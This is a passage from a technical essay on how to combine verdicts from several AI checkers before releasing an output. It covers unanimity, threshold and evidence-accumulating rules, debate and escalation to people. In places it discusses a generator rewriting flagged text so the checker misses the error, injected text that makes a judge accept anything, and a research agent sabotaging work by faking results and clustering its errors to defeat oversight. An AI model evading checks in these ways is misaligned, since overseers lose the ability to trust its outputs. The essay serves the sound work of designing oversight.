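Both rates are below the 15% acceptance rate for Sonnet's honest mistakes. The questions Sonnet got wrong were probably hard for Haiku too, while the deception tests included the easy questions. A low acceptance rate for planted errors can therefore make a check look safer than it is against the generator's own errors. Testing only two sets of instructions is also weak evidence about how the check would handle a generator that has learned through training what this checker accepts.

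### One checker can stop everything

If every check must agree, a checker that accepts everything does limited damage because the other n − 1 checks still apply, but one that rejects everything stops every release. The rule therefore protects well against an attacker who wants a bad output released, since every check would have to wrongly accept it, but poorly against one who wants to shut the system down. A broken prompt or an unavailable document can also shut it down.

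Operators can reduce this risk by checking whether each objection is real. Shao and colleagues added this step, which they call meta-verification, because they had been rewarding the checker for giving a proof the right score. It could therefore earn full reward by inventing a fault in a proof that was wrong for another reason. Mathematicians graded the checker's reviews, and the researchers trained another model to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Using that model's grades in the checker's training raised the average quality of its reviews from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the same model, without making its scores less accurate.

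They then used both models to label proofs automatically. A proof counted as correct only if no check raised an objection that survived review. It received a low score only if enough reviews gave it that score and were each upheld by a majority of second-level assessments. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks it agreed well with expert judgment. Huang and Yang include a similar but optional review, which deletes mistaken objections before the generator sees them.

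In a debate-based check, the judge already does this job, so the operator should require unanimity among the judges' verdicts and not among the checkers, who may object to everything. Where checkers only vote, a second-level review can be worth its cost. Take the worked example, with a_g = 0.95 and a_b = 0.20, and suppose that a reviewer overturns 80% of mistaken objections but also 10% of valid ones. Each check then passes 99% of good outputs and 28% of bad ones. Assuming independent errors:

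| Rule | Good outputs released | Bad outputs released |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks, no review of objections | 85.7% | 0.8% |
| Three checks with review | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Four checks with review | 96.1% | 0.6% |

Four reviewed checks do better than three unreviewed ones on both counts, but only if the reviewer rarely dismisses a valid objection. A reviewer that shares the generator's blind spots will dismiss valid objections about the errors they both miss.

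### Computation, delay and empty results

A system that runs its checks one after another can stop at the first rejection, but it must complete every check before it releases an output. Under unanimity, good outputs therefore take the most computation to review. The DeepSeek search needs 4,096 reviews before it revises anything. If each of the 512 new proofs in an iteration also gets 64 reviews, that iteration adds 32,768. Running the checks in parallel saves time, but each set of revisions still can't start until the slowest review it uses is finished.

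Huang and colleagues measured the token use of a smaller search with Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the six 2025 olympiad problems. Answering directly scored 13 of 42 points and used 129,000 price-weighted tokens (tokens are the units of text that models process). A revision loop with 12 whole-proof checks scored 17 points and used 1.31 million. Checking the whole proof and then progressively smaller parts scored 22 points and used 985,000, because it caught obvious errors early and closely checked only the proofs that passed the earlier checks.

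Revision can also make a solution worse. The solution to one olympiad problem earned six points without checking and four with either checking method, though each score came from a single run. On another set of contest problems, Huang and colleagues found that revision made some correct solutions incorrect, although overall accuracy still rose. A mistaken objection may therefore worsen an output as well as delay it, if the generator revises the output to address the objection.

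When every check must agree, sometimes no output passes. In a contest, the researchers can still submit the highest-scoring proof and hope for partial credit. A release system that did this would be abandoning its rule in the cases where the checks had found the most fault. Sedoc and colleagues suggest sending such cases to a more capable model, spending more computation on them, or asking a person. An operator who requires unanimity should decide in advance which of these to do and budget for it.

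The outputs that pass every check may be the least useful ones, because outputs that make fewer claims are more likely to pass. Suppose that each check has a 0.5% chance of wrongly objecting to any given true claim, and that nothing else can cause a rejection. An output with two true claims passes one check 99% of the time, and one with ten passes 95% of the time. If there are 64 checks, the shorter output has a 53% chance of passing them all and the longer one has a 4% chance, so the shorter one is 13 times as likely to pass.

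None of these experiments measured whether cautious outputs survive best. Sedoc and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so the generator had to commit to an option. DeepSeek's scoring rules penalise omissions, and a mathematical proof that leaves out the hard part is incomplete. There is no such standard of completeness for a research summary or advice about a lease. If every check also tests informativeness, an output has to be cautious enough for the check that is strictest about accuracy and specific enough for the one that is strictest about detail, and perhaps no output is both. An operator could measure whether caution helps outputs survive by submitting a full answer and a vague but true answer to each question and comparing how many of each kind pass.

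### Revising until nothing fails

Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a single review of a fixed claim. The DeepSeek search and Huang and Yang's pipeline both revise and review proofs repeatedly, so the final consecutive acceptances can't be treated as if the proof had been chosen before the reviews began.

If someone picks a proof in advance and it passes all 64 checks, they can be 95% confident that the checker accepts that proof at least 95% of the time. Passing is weaker evidence when the proof comes from a search through thousands, because the search tends to find proofs that the checker is unusually likely to accept, which can include ones it accepts wrongly. Sedoc and colleagues similarly say that restarting a dialogue until it ends in acceptance makes the verdict too optimistic.

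Revision adds another problem. The generator reads the objections, so instead of fixing an error it may rewrite the passage in a way that stops the checker from noticing the error. Barkallah and colleagues cite research on a failure called a "Cognitive Well", in which a checker overlooks the same basic mistake in a family of proofs. The researchers who described this failure responded by extracting the proofs' lemmas (intermediate results) and checking them in a fresh context.

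An operator can also hold some checks back from the revision loop, preferably ones that use different evidence or a different method, and run them once on the final version. If the output fails, the operator has to withhold it, because sending it back for revision would make the held-back checks part of the loop and they would lose their usefulness.

### Jurors who know that everyone must agree

Criminal juries have long had to reach unanimous verdicts, a rule usually defended as protecting innocent defendants. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed that the rule can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted if jurors vote strategically. In their model, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals common, and a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

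Suppose a jury of 12 must be unanimous to convict, and each juror forms a private impression that is right 80% of the time. Half of all defendants are guilty, and the jurors consider the two kinds of error equally bad. If every juror votes according to their impression, the jury convicts about four in every billion innocent defendants but acquits 93% of the guilty.

A juror who thinks ahead notices that one vote matters only when the other 11 all vote to convict. If those 11 are honest, their impressions outweigh the juror's own doubts, so the juror should vote to convict as well. But if every doubtful juror did this, the other votes would carry no information. The stable result lies in between, with doubtful jurors voting to convict with some probability σ. At that point they are equally well off voting either way, so

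0.2 × (0.8 + 0.2σ)¹¹ = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8σ)¹¹.

The brackets contain the chances that another juror votes to convict a guilty defendant and an innocent one. The solution is σ ≈ 0.81. The jury then convicts 14% of innocent defendants and acquits 37% of guilty ones. If seven votes were enough to convict and everyone voted honestly, it would convict 0.4% of innocent defendants and acquit 1.9% of guilty ones. A unanimous jury of three strategic voters would convict 8% of innocent defendants, so enlarging it to 12 increases wrongful convictions. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* notes that under unanimity the chance of convicting an innocent person does not approach zero as the jury grows.

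People do behave partly like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six in the laboratory. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory fitted individual votes better than group decisions. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) considers mistrials and communication between jurors. The paper's 1997 draft gives general conditions under which, with these included, honest voting is stable and unanimity does better than any other voting rule.

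Releasing an output corresponds to conviction. The result would apply if checkers knew that release required unanimity, cared about the group's decision, and reasoned about what the other votes implied. An ordinary AI checker, which receives one output and no information about other checks, meets none of these conditions. DeepSeek's training also rewarded each review for matching an expert's score, regardless of the other reviews.

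A designer could create the problem, however, by mentioning in the prompt that 63 other reviewers must also agree, or by rewarding all the checkers together in training according to whether the release was right. Each checker would then have a reason to let a doubtful output through. It is safer to keep the rule out of the prompt and reward every verdict separately. Operators can cause similar damage if they respond to a low release rate by telling the checkers to overlook anything that isn't clearly wrong. This raises a_b for each check, although the number of acceptances looks as impressive as before.

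### When agreement is suspicious

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when there is a small chance that something has gone wrong with all the evidence at once. This problem can arise even when no one acts strategically.

One of their examples is an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people. A witness normally identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of parades, a hidden bias, such as a suspect who stands out from the others, makes each witness 90% likely to pick the suspect, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, but ten raise it to only about 59%, because ten identifications in a row are much more likely in a biased parade than in a fair one. Even if only one parade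 in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, had to acquit a defendant if every judge voted guilty. According to the Talmud, this is because the court must wait until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

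This argument carries over to AI checkers more readily than the one about strategic voters. A document might fail to load, or an output might contain text that makes the judge accept anything. Suppose this happens with one output in 1,000, regardless of whether the output is good, and that every check then accepts. As before, 10% of outputs are bad and working checks pass 20% of those. The effect of 64 unanimous acceptances depends on how often working checks pass good outputs:

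| Chance that a working check passes a good output | Bad share after 5 acceptances | Bad share after 64 acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% | 4.9% |
| 99.8% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first row, almost half of the outputs that pass 64 checks do so because the checks are broken. In the second, good outputs nearly always pass, so unanimity is no cause for concern. Unanimity is a warning sign when good outputs usually fail some checks. The same arithmetic makes the bad share rise with more checks when some bad outputs always pass, but here the fault lies in the checks and the operator may be able to repair it.

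The effect also depends on how complete the failure is. Gunn and colleagues note that if the faulty test still responds slightly to the truth, confidence falls for a while and then recovers as results accumulate. If it doesn't respond at all, further results won't help. Copying the Sanhedrin by rejecting every output on which the checks agree would be a mistake for most release checks, since three checks with a_g = 0.95 agree on 86% of good outputs. A sensible response to surprising agreement is to run the same checks on an output with a known, similar error and see whether they accept that too, which would reveal the fault.

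### When a false acceptance is very costly

The best argument for unanimity holds even when the checks' errors are closely related. A bad output has to pass every check, so it can't pass more often than it passes the strictest one. A majority vote doesn't guarantee this, because two lenient checks can outvote a strict one. The loss of good outputs is also limited, because if each of n checks wrongly rejects a share r of them, together the checks reject at most n × r. With r = 0.1%, 64 checks reject at most 6.4%.

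Unanimity therefore suits cases in which a wrong release does great harm and a rejection only means trying again. How much harm justifies another check can be calculated. Let releasing a good output be worth 1 and releasing a bad one cost L, ignore the cost of computation, and count a withheld output as 0. Another check is worthwhile if L is greater than the number of good outputs it loses divided by the number of bad ones it stops. For the worked example, L has to exceed these values:

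| Check added | Independent errors | 5% of bad outputs always pass |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Second | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Third | 13 | 20 |
| Fourth | 60 | 123 |
| Fifth | 286 | 737 |

If a bad release does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good, a fifth check is worthwhile in both columns. With independent errors, five checks on 1,000 outputs release 696 good ones and 0.03 bad ones, so the benefit is 696 and the expected harm is 32. If 5% of the bad outputs always pass, the same checks release five bad outputs, and the expected harm is about 5,000, so the operator would do better to release nothing.

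At that level of harm, the fifth check matters much less than the number of bad outputs that no check will catch. To break even, the operator would have to get that number below about 0.7 per 1,000 generated outputs, either by improving the generator or by adding a check that fails for different reasons.

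## Rules that tolerate some disagreement

A threshold rule releases an output if at least k of n checks accept it. Setting k below n keeps an occasional mistaken rejection from blocking a good output, but it also lets through some bad outputs that a check correctly rejected. *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) shows how to choose k and n from measured error rates.

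### Repeated Checking with Regeneration

In a method called Repeated Checking with Regeneration, a generator writes an output and n copies of a checker model vote on it independently. The votes can differ because each run involves some randomness. If at least k copies approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise it discards the output, generates a new one from scratch and repeats the vote. There is no debate, and the generator never sees the objections, so it can't learn to evade them.

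The chance that an output gets at least k approvals is the sum given earlier for majority votes, taken over every i from k to n. Let p_g be this chance for a good output and p_b the chance for a bad one. The failure rate, meaning the bad share of released outputs, is

b × p_b / (b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g).

If one check costs c times as much as generating one output, the average cost of a release, in multiples of the cost of generating one output, is

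(1 + n × c) / (b × p_b + (1 − b) × p_g).

The denominator is the share of outputs that pass, so a stricter rule costs more partly because it rejects more outputs. Watts and Sokol try every combination of n and k and keep those that no other combination beats on both cost and failure rate.

They also prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the number of checks rises, provided that the output with the highest approval rate, among all those the generator might produce, is safe. Suppose checks approve the best safe output 90% of the time and the most convincing unsafe one 70% of the time. If the system runs 100 checks and requires at least 82 approvals, the safe output passes more than 99% of the time and the unsafe one less than 1%. More checks widen the gap. But if some unsafe output had an approval rate of 95%, raising the threshold would eventually lead the system to approve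 only that output.

Watts and Sokol concede that nobody can fully guarantee the condition when the number of possible outputs is enormous. The proof also implies that, in the limit, the system releases only the single most-approved output. That output could be bland and uninformative, and the system may have to generate a great many others before producing it.

### A mathematics problem and a chatbot

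In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini solved a short algebra problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a plausible wrong answer. Without checks, the model's reply was wrong 62 times out of 100. The checkers saw the problem and the final answer but not the user's insistence. In the other experiment, a customer service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep information confidential when given a prompt designed to extract it. It failed in 11 of 50 trials, or 22%.

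Watts and Sokol first measured the error rates by checking every sampled output 50 times:

| | Bad outputs (b) | Good outputs approved (a_g) | Bad outputs approved (a_b) | Cost of one check (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62% | 72.9% | 20.6% | 0.29 |
| Chatbot | 22% | 95.3% | 18.4% | 1.41 |

They then ran each system until it had released 1,000 outputs, using six checks and, by their account, requiring four approvals. In the mathematics task, 15.6% of the released answers were wrong, and the cost was 6.6 times that of an unchecked answer. In the chatbot task, 3.2% of the released replies were unsafe.

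The results fit a requirement of three approvals out of six better than a requirement of four. For the mathematics task, the paper's formula predicts a 15.5% failure rate, which matches the measured rates if three approvals are required. Requiring four would give about 3.7%. The system released 1,000 of 2,405 answers, or 42%, and the expected release rate is 43% with three approvals and 31% with four. The predicted 2.2% for the chatbot task also matches three approvals, since four would give 0.35%. The experiments therefore support the formulas, but they probably understate what requiring four approvals would achieve.

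The drop from 22% to 3.2% also overstates the effect of the checks. The system rejected 137 chatbot replies, 136 of them correctly, and released 32 unsafe ones. The generator therefore produced 168 unsafe replies out of 1,137, or only 15%, during the experiment. The checks let through 19% of the unsafe replies, whereas the formula predicts 8% for a three-of-six rule.

### Why the gains slow down

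The formula assumes that all bad outputs have the same approval rate. When the rates differ, as in the earlier example of bad outputs that always pass, a strict rule removes the obvious failures and leaves the convincing ones.

Watts and Sokol therefore made another estimate, which gives each sampled output its own approval rate and averages the results. It predicted failure rates of 17.2% in the mathematics task and 4.2% in the chatbot task. The measured chatbot failure rate was 3.2% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.5%), which is compatible with this estimate but not with the 2.2% predicted by assuming equal approval rates.

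The two estimates disagree more as the target gets stricter. With equal approval rates, cutting failures tenfold adds about 3.8 times the unchecked cost to a mathematics answer and 3.5 times to a chatbot reply. With varying rates, it adds 9.9 and 13.4 times. Watts and Sokol extrapolate to one failure in a trillion, which would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked output in the mathematics task and 160 times in the chatbot task. Their samples can't support this extrapolation, because a sample of 50 has a 95% chance of missing a deceptive kind of reply that makes up one output in 1,000.

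### When unanimity is cheap

With the measured rates, the formulas give these failure rates and costs:

| Approvals required | Mathematics: failures | Mathematics: cost | Chatbot: failures | Chatbot: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 62% | 1 | 22% | 1 |
| 1 of 1 | 32% | 3.2 | 5.2% | 3.1 |
| 3 of 3 | 3.6% | 12.3 | 0.20% | 7.7 |
| 4 of 6 | 3.7% | 8.8 | 0.35% | 12.1 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.0% | 20.0 | 0.04% | 10.3 |
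| 6 of 6 | 0.08% | 48.3 | 0.001% | 16.2 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.11% | 17.6 | 0.005% | 17.7 |

These figures assume that all good outputs are equally likely to be approved, and likewise all bad ones, so the smallest failure rates are too optimistic. The comparison between rules is still informative. In the mathematics task, requiring seven approvals out of nine takes less computation than requiring four out of four and is about nine times safer. A unanimous rule needs six checks to reach a failure rate of about 0.1%, and it takes almost three times as much computation as seven of nine because only 15% of correct answers get six approvals in a row.

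In the chatbot task, requiring approval from all three of three checks works better than requiring four of six, because it uses fewer checks and lets through fewer failures. Unanimity discards few good replies when each check nearly always passes them. Here, good replies pass each check 95% of the time, so requiring three approvals discards only 14% of them.

The difference arises because a rejection is stronger evidence in the chatbot task than in the mathematics task. A rejection multiplies the odds that an output is good by (1 − a_g)/(1 − a_b). This cuts the odds by a factor of 17 in the chatbot task but only about three in the mathematics task, where a single approval more than offsets it by multiplying the odds by 3.5. Under a unanimity rule, one rejection is enough to block an output in either task.

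### Counting evidence instead of votes

An operator can multiply the evidence for an output by how much more likely each verdict is for a good output than for a bad one, and stop when the evidence is high enough. In the earlier worked example, with a_g = 0.95 and a_b = 0.20, an acceptance multiplies the evidence by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 and a rejection multiplies it by 0.05/0.80 = 0.0625. The evidence starts at 1 and, for a bad output, doesn't change on average, because 0.20 × 4.75 + 0.80 × 0.0625 = 1. At most 1% of bad outputs can therefore ever reach 100, as with Zhang and colleagues' evidence score, but here a single rejection doesn't end the review.

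With a threshold of 100, the system releases an output after three acceptances and no rejections, five acceptances and one rejection, or seven acceptances and two rejections. The table compares this rule, limited to nine checks, with two fixed rules that stop as soon as the outcome is certain. It covers 1,000 outputs, 100 of them bad, and assumes independent errors:

| Rule | Good outputs released | Bad outputs released | Average checks per output |
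|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 772 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| 4 of 5 | 880 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Evidence reaches 100 | 895 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

The evidence rule keeps 123 good outputs that unanimity would discard, with less than one extra check per output. If 5% of bad outputs always pass, as in the earlier example of shared errors, each of these rules releases about five bad outputs. Unanimity then discards more than 100 additional good outputs but stops almost no more bad ones.

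Tests of voting by AI judges have found similar limits. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that most of the improvement from repeated votes comes within three to five votes. In *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026), early stopping kept the verdicts of a five-vote majority while using 4.69 calls on average, but combining votes brought no gain when the errors were fully shared. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that adding four exact copies of one judge to a jury raised its cost and its error. It proposes instead to stop adding judges once the next one would improve results on test cases by less than a set amount.

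In a debate-based check, rejections also come with reasons, so they don't all have to count equally. A counterexample that the judge has verified is enough to reject the output, even if nine other debates ended in acceptance, but a quibble about wording shouldn't outweigh nine acceptances. An operator using a threshold rule should therefore apply the second-level check of objections first, and let acceptances outvote only the objections that this check doesn't confirm.

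### Why waiting for a good result misleads

Stopping early is safe only if the rule accounts for how many times an output may be checked. *BARS* (2026) describes a voting rule that stops as soon as a set number of consecutive answers agree. Suppose an operator used a similar rule for release and kept checking an output until it passed three checks in a row. A bad output with a 20% chance of passing each check would pass the first three only 0.8% of the time, but it would pass three in a row within 20 checks 11% of the time.

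Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study this problem in systems that revise their output after each evaluation. Their solution has three steps. Before deployment, the operator collects wrong outputs that nevertheless received high scores. During use, the system ranks each new score against this pool. If the pool has m scores, and r of them are at least as high as the new one, the system computes

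p = (1 + r) / (m + 1).

A small p means even convincing failures rarely score so well. The system turns each p into a factor that is larger when p is smaller, then multiplies the factors. It releases the current output when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable chance of releasing anything on a task the system can't solve.

Cho and Sun tested this on programming problems. A small model wrote ten programs for each problem, one after another, and the release rule used only how many of 30 visible tests each program passed. A further 70 tests, which were hidden, determined whether a program was correct. The model wrote at least one correct program for 148 problems and none for the other 30.

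| Release rule | Unsolved problems with a release | Solved problems with a release | Wrong releases on solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is confident in its own text | 77% | 78% | 12% |
| Test score is high and stable | 23% | 93% | 2.9% |
| One calibrated score, α = 10% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 10% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 5% | 0% | 74% | 0.9% |

The rule based on one calibrated score released nothing because 24 of the 170 programs in the pool were wrong but had passed all 30 visible tests. Even a perfect score therefore gave p = 25/171, or about 0.15, which is above the 0.10 cutoff. Accumulating evidence across programs solved this, because each perfect score multiplied the evidence by about 1.56 and six of them took it past the cutoff of 10. However, this delayed release to the sixth program on average, instead of the second or third. Zero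 false releases on only 30 unsolved problems is also compatible with a true false-release rate of up to nearly 10%.

On one of the unsolved problems, the model's programs were wrong every time but passed 29 of the 30 visible tests at all ten steps. The evidence grew by about 19% a step and reached 5.5 after the tenth. At that rate it would have passed 10 at the fourteenth step, though Cho and Sun present the result as a success. A generator that keeps making the same mistake breaks the guarantee's assumption that, whatever has happened so far, the next score on an unsolvable task is no more likely to be high than one drawn from the pool.

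The guarantee also weakens if the system changes after calibration. If the distribution of p drifts by at most ε at each step and each step multiplies the evidence by at most M, the limit α rises to α(1 + Mε)ᵀ after T steps. With M = 2, ε = 5% and ten steps, a limit of 10% becomes 26%. An operator who updates the generator should rebuild the pool.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) limits the opposite error, keeping the share of successful runs that are wrongly stopped below a chosen limit. The system monitors an AI agent at work and stops it when the evidence suggests that it will fail. After each action, a verifier model scores the work so far. The system estimates how much more likely that sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one, and stops the agent if the ratio exceeds a threshold set on past successful runs. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit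 needs at least 116 successful runs to set the threshold.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested their method on questions that require combining several facts, with the limit on false alarms set at 40%. It caught 78% of failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. On mathematics problems, stopping early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of the computation. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the roles of success and failure would limit missed failures instead. Most release checks need that version, but they tested only the limit on false alarms.

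### Adjusting the rule in use

The operator can also base the threshold on experience. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), an agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. Several overseers score every action, and the system adds up how far each action's scores differ from those of the default. It multiplies this total by a caution level λ, subtracts the result from the agent's own rating of the action, and picks the action with the highest remainder. The overseers don't have to agree, because an action the agent rates highly can still be picked if one overseer is concerned, but not if the concerns of many add up.

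After each action, the system updates its caution:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α).

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the target rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5%, one harmful action raises λ by the same amount that 19 harmless ones lower it. The long-run rate of harm converges to at most α, even if someone chooses the situations to defeat the system, provided that the system always falls back on a safe default when it is cautious enough. The approach uses conformal methods, which calibrate decisions on observed outcomes without assuming how the scores are produced. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, the measured rates closely matched the targets.

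For a release check, the default would be to withhold the output. But the operator must find out which released outputs were bad, which can be difficult. A user will soon notice a program that crashes, but may never notice a false claim in a research summary. Because the rule relaxes whenever nothing seems wrong, undetected errors make it more lenient.

An operator can save work by verifying only a sample of outputs. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested this on mathematics problems with an error limit of 40%. Verifying 199 cases instead of all 2,000 kept errors under the limit. But the system took ten times as long to establish that it could act safely, and it accepted 47% of outputs instead of 93%.

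### Sending disagreements to a person

When a vote is split, a system can seek help instead of releasing or rejecting the output. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that scores possible actions and keeps those above a threshold calibrated on instructions with known answers. If only one action remains, the robot performs it. Otherwise, it asks for help. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies the idea to AI judges. A cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. The system guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people, which is useful only if the people are right.

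In the worked example, suppose the system releases outputs that pass all three checks and sends those that pass exactly two to a person. The person would see 131 of the 1,000 outputs, 122 of them good. If the person never erred, the system would release 893 good outputs instead of 772, and still only 0.8 bad ones. If the person were wrong 10% of the time, it would release 881 good outputs and 1.8 bad ones. Because 93% of the cases sent for review are good, the person may also stop looking closely.

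Disagreement among judges reveals only some of their errors. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), panels of three AI judges assessed claims against evidence. In 27 cases, the evidence conflicted but the panel still ruled one way. The judges were unanimous in 14 of these cases, so asking a person to review split votes would have caught at most 13. When any judge could block a ruling by reporting a conflict, 89% of the conflicting cases were identified, but accuracy on claims with a clear answer was 67%, compared with 78% for direct verdicts.

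*AURA* (2026) selects cases for human review based partly on how uncertain the verdict is and partly on how much the case differs from those people have already reviewed. The second criterion can flag unfamiliar mistakes even when the verdict is confident. A simpler precaution is to have people review a random sample of unanimous acceptances, which also provides an estimate of how many bad outputs are accepted unanimously and so would pass under any voting rule.

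### What the debate safety case tolerates

How much disagreement a rule can tolerate depends on what a bad release could do. Buhl and colleagues address this in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre.

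In the sketch, debates judge each of the agent's actions, and the company regularly retrains the agent on the verdicts. This is meant to keep the share of mistaken actions below a rate ε, so some bad actions are acceptable. For the finished paper, the company trains a separate checker to debate whether it contains untrue claims and whether it answers the original question. The company uses the paper only if it passes all n debates.

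Buhl and colleagues give no value for ε or n. Whether ε is low enough depends on Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. They treat every error as if the agent had chosen it to do the most damage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, ε is 0.1%, and Z is 30. The average run then contains ten bad actions. If they occurred independently, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30. But the average would also be ten if a third of runs contained 30 bad actions and the rest contained none, and an agent attempting sabotage would have reason to concentrate its errors. An operator therefore needs a limit on errors within each run as well as on average.

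The argument rests on further assumptions:

- Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better, and neither is deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn a higher reward.
- Winning strategies in the debate are honest ones, which requires that obfuscated arguments fail and that the human judgments behind the verdicts are mostly right.
- Retraining during use keeps the error rate from rising.
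- The setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad actions can't cause great harm.

Buhl and colleagues say that current techniques don't support a strong argument of this kind, and that a major gap is the lack of a way to rule out avoided strategies. The sketch also fails by definition where one error could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late and the agent might behave well until it had a chance to cause such an error. Buhl and colleagues suggest debating candidate actions before the agent takes them, but expect this to solve only part of the problem.

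Requiring all n debates to pass the paper is stricter than average error rates alone would justify. If a sound paper passes each debate 95% of the time and the debates err independently, requiring ten passes would discard 40% of sound papers, each of which took a 12-hour run. Requiring at least nine passes out of ten would discard 9%. If unsound papers pass each debate 20% of the time, about four in a million would pass under the looser rule. But these averages wouldn't hold for an agent trying to deceive the checker, and the one dissenting debate might be the only one to find the sabotage. The company could have people investigate a lone objection and release the paper only if they find the objection baseless.

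Researchers in safety engineering object to relying so heavily on the release decision. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that safety cases for advanced AI tend to treat a system as safe because its developer found no problem before deployment. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests only add to that evidence. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch, because its main evidence concerns training, which continues during use. An operator lacks such evidence if they add repeated checks to a finished model without knowing how it came to behave as it does.
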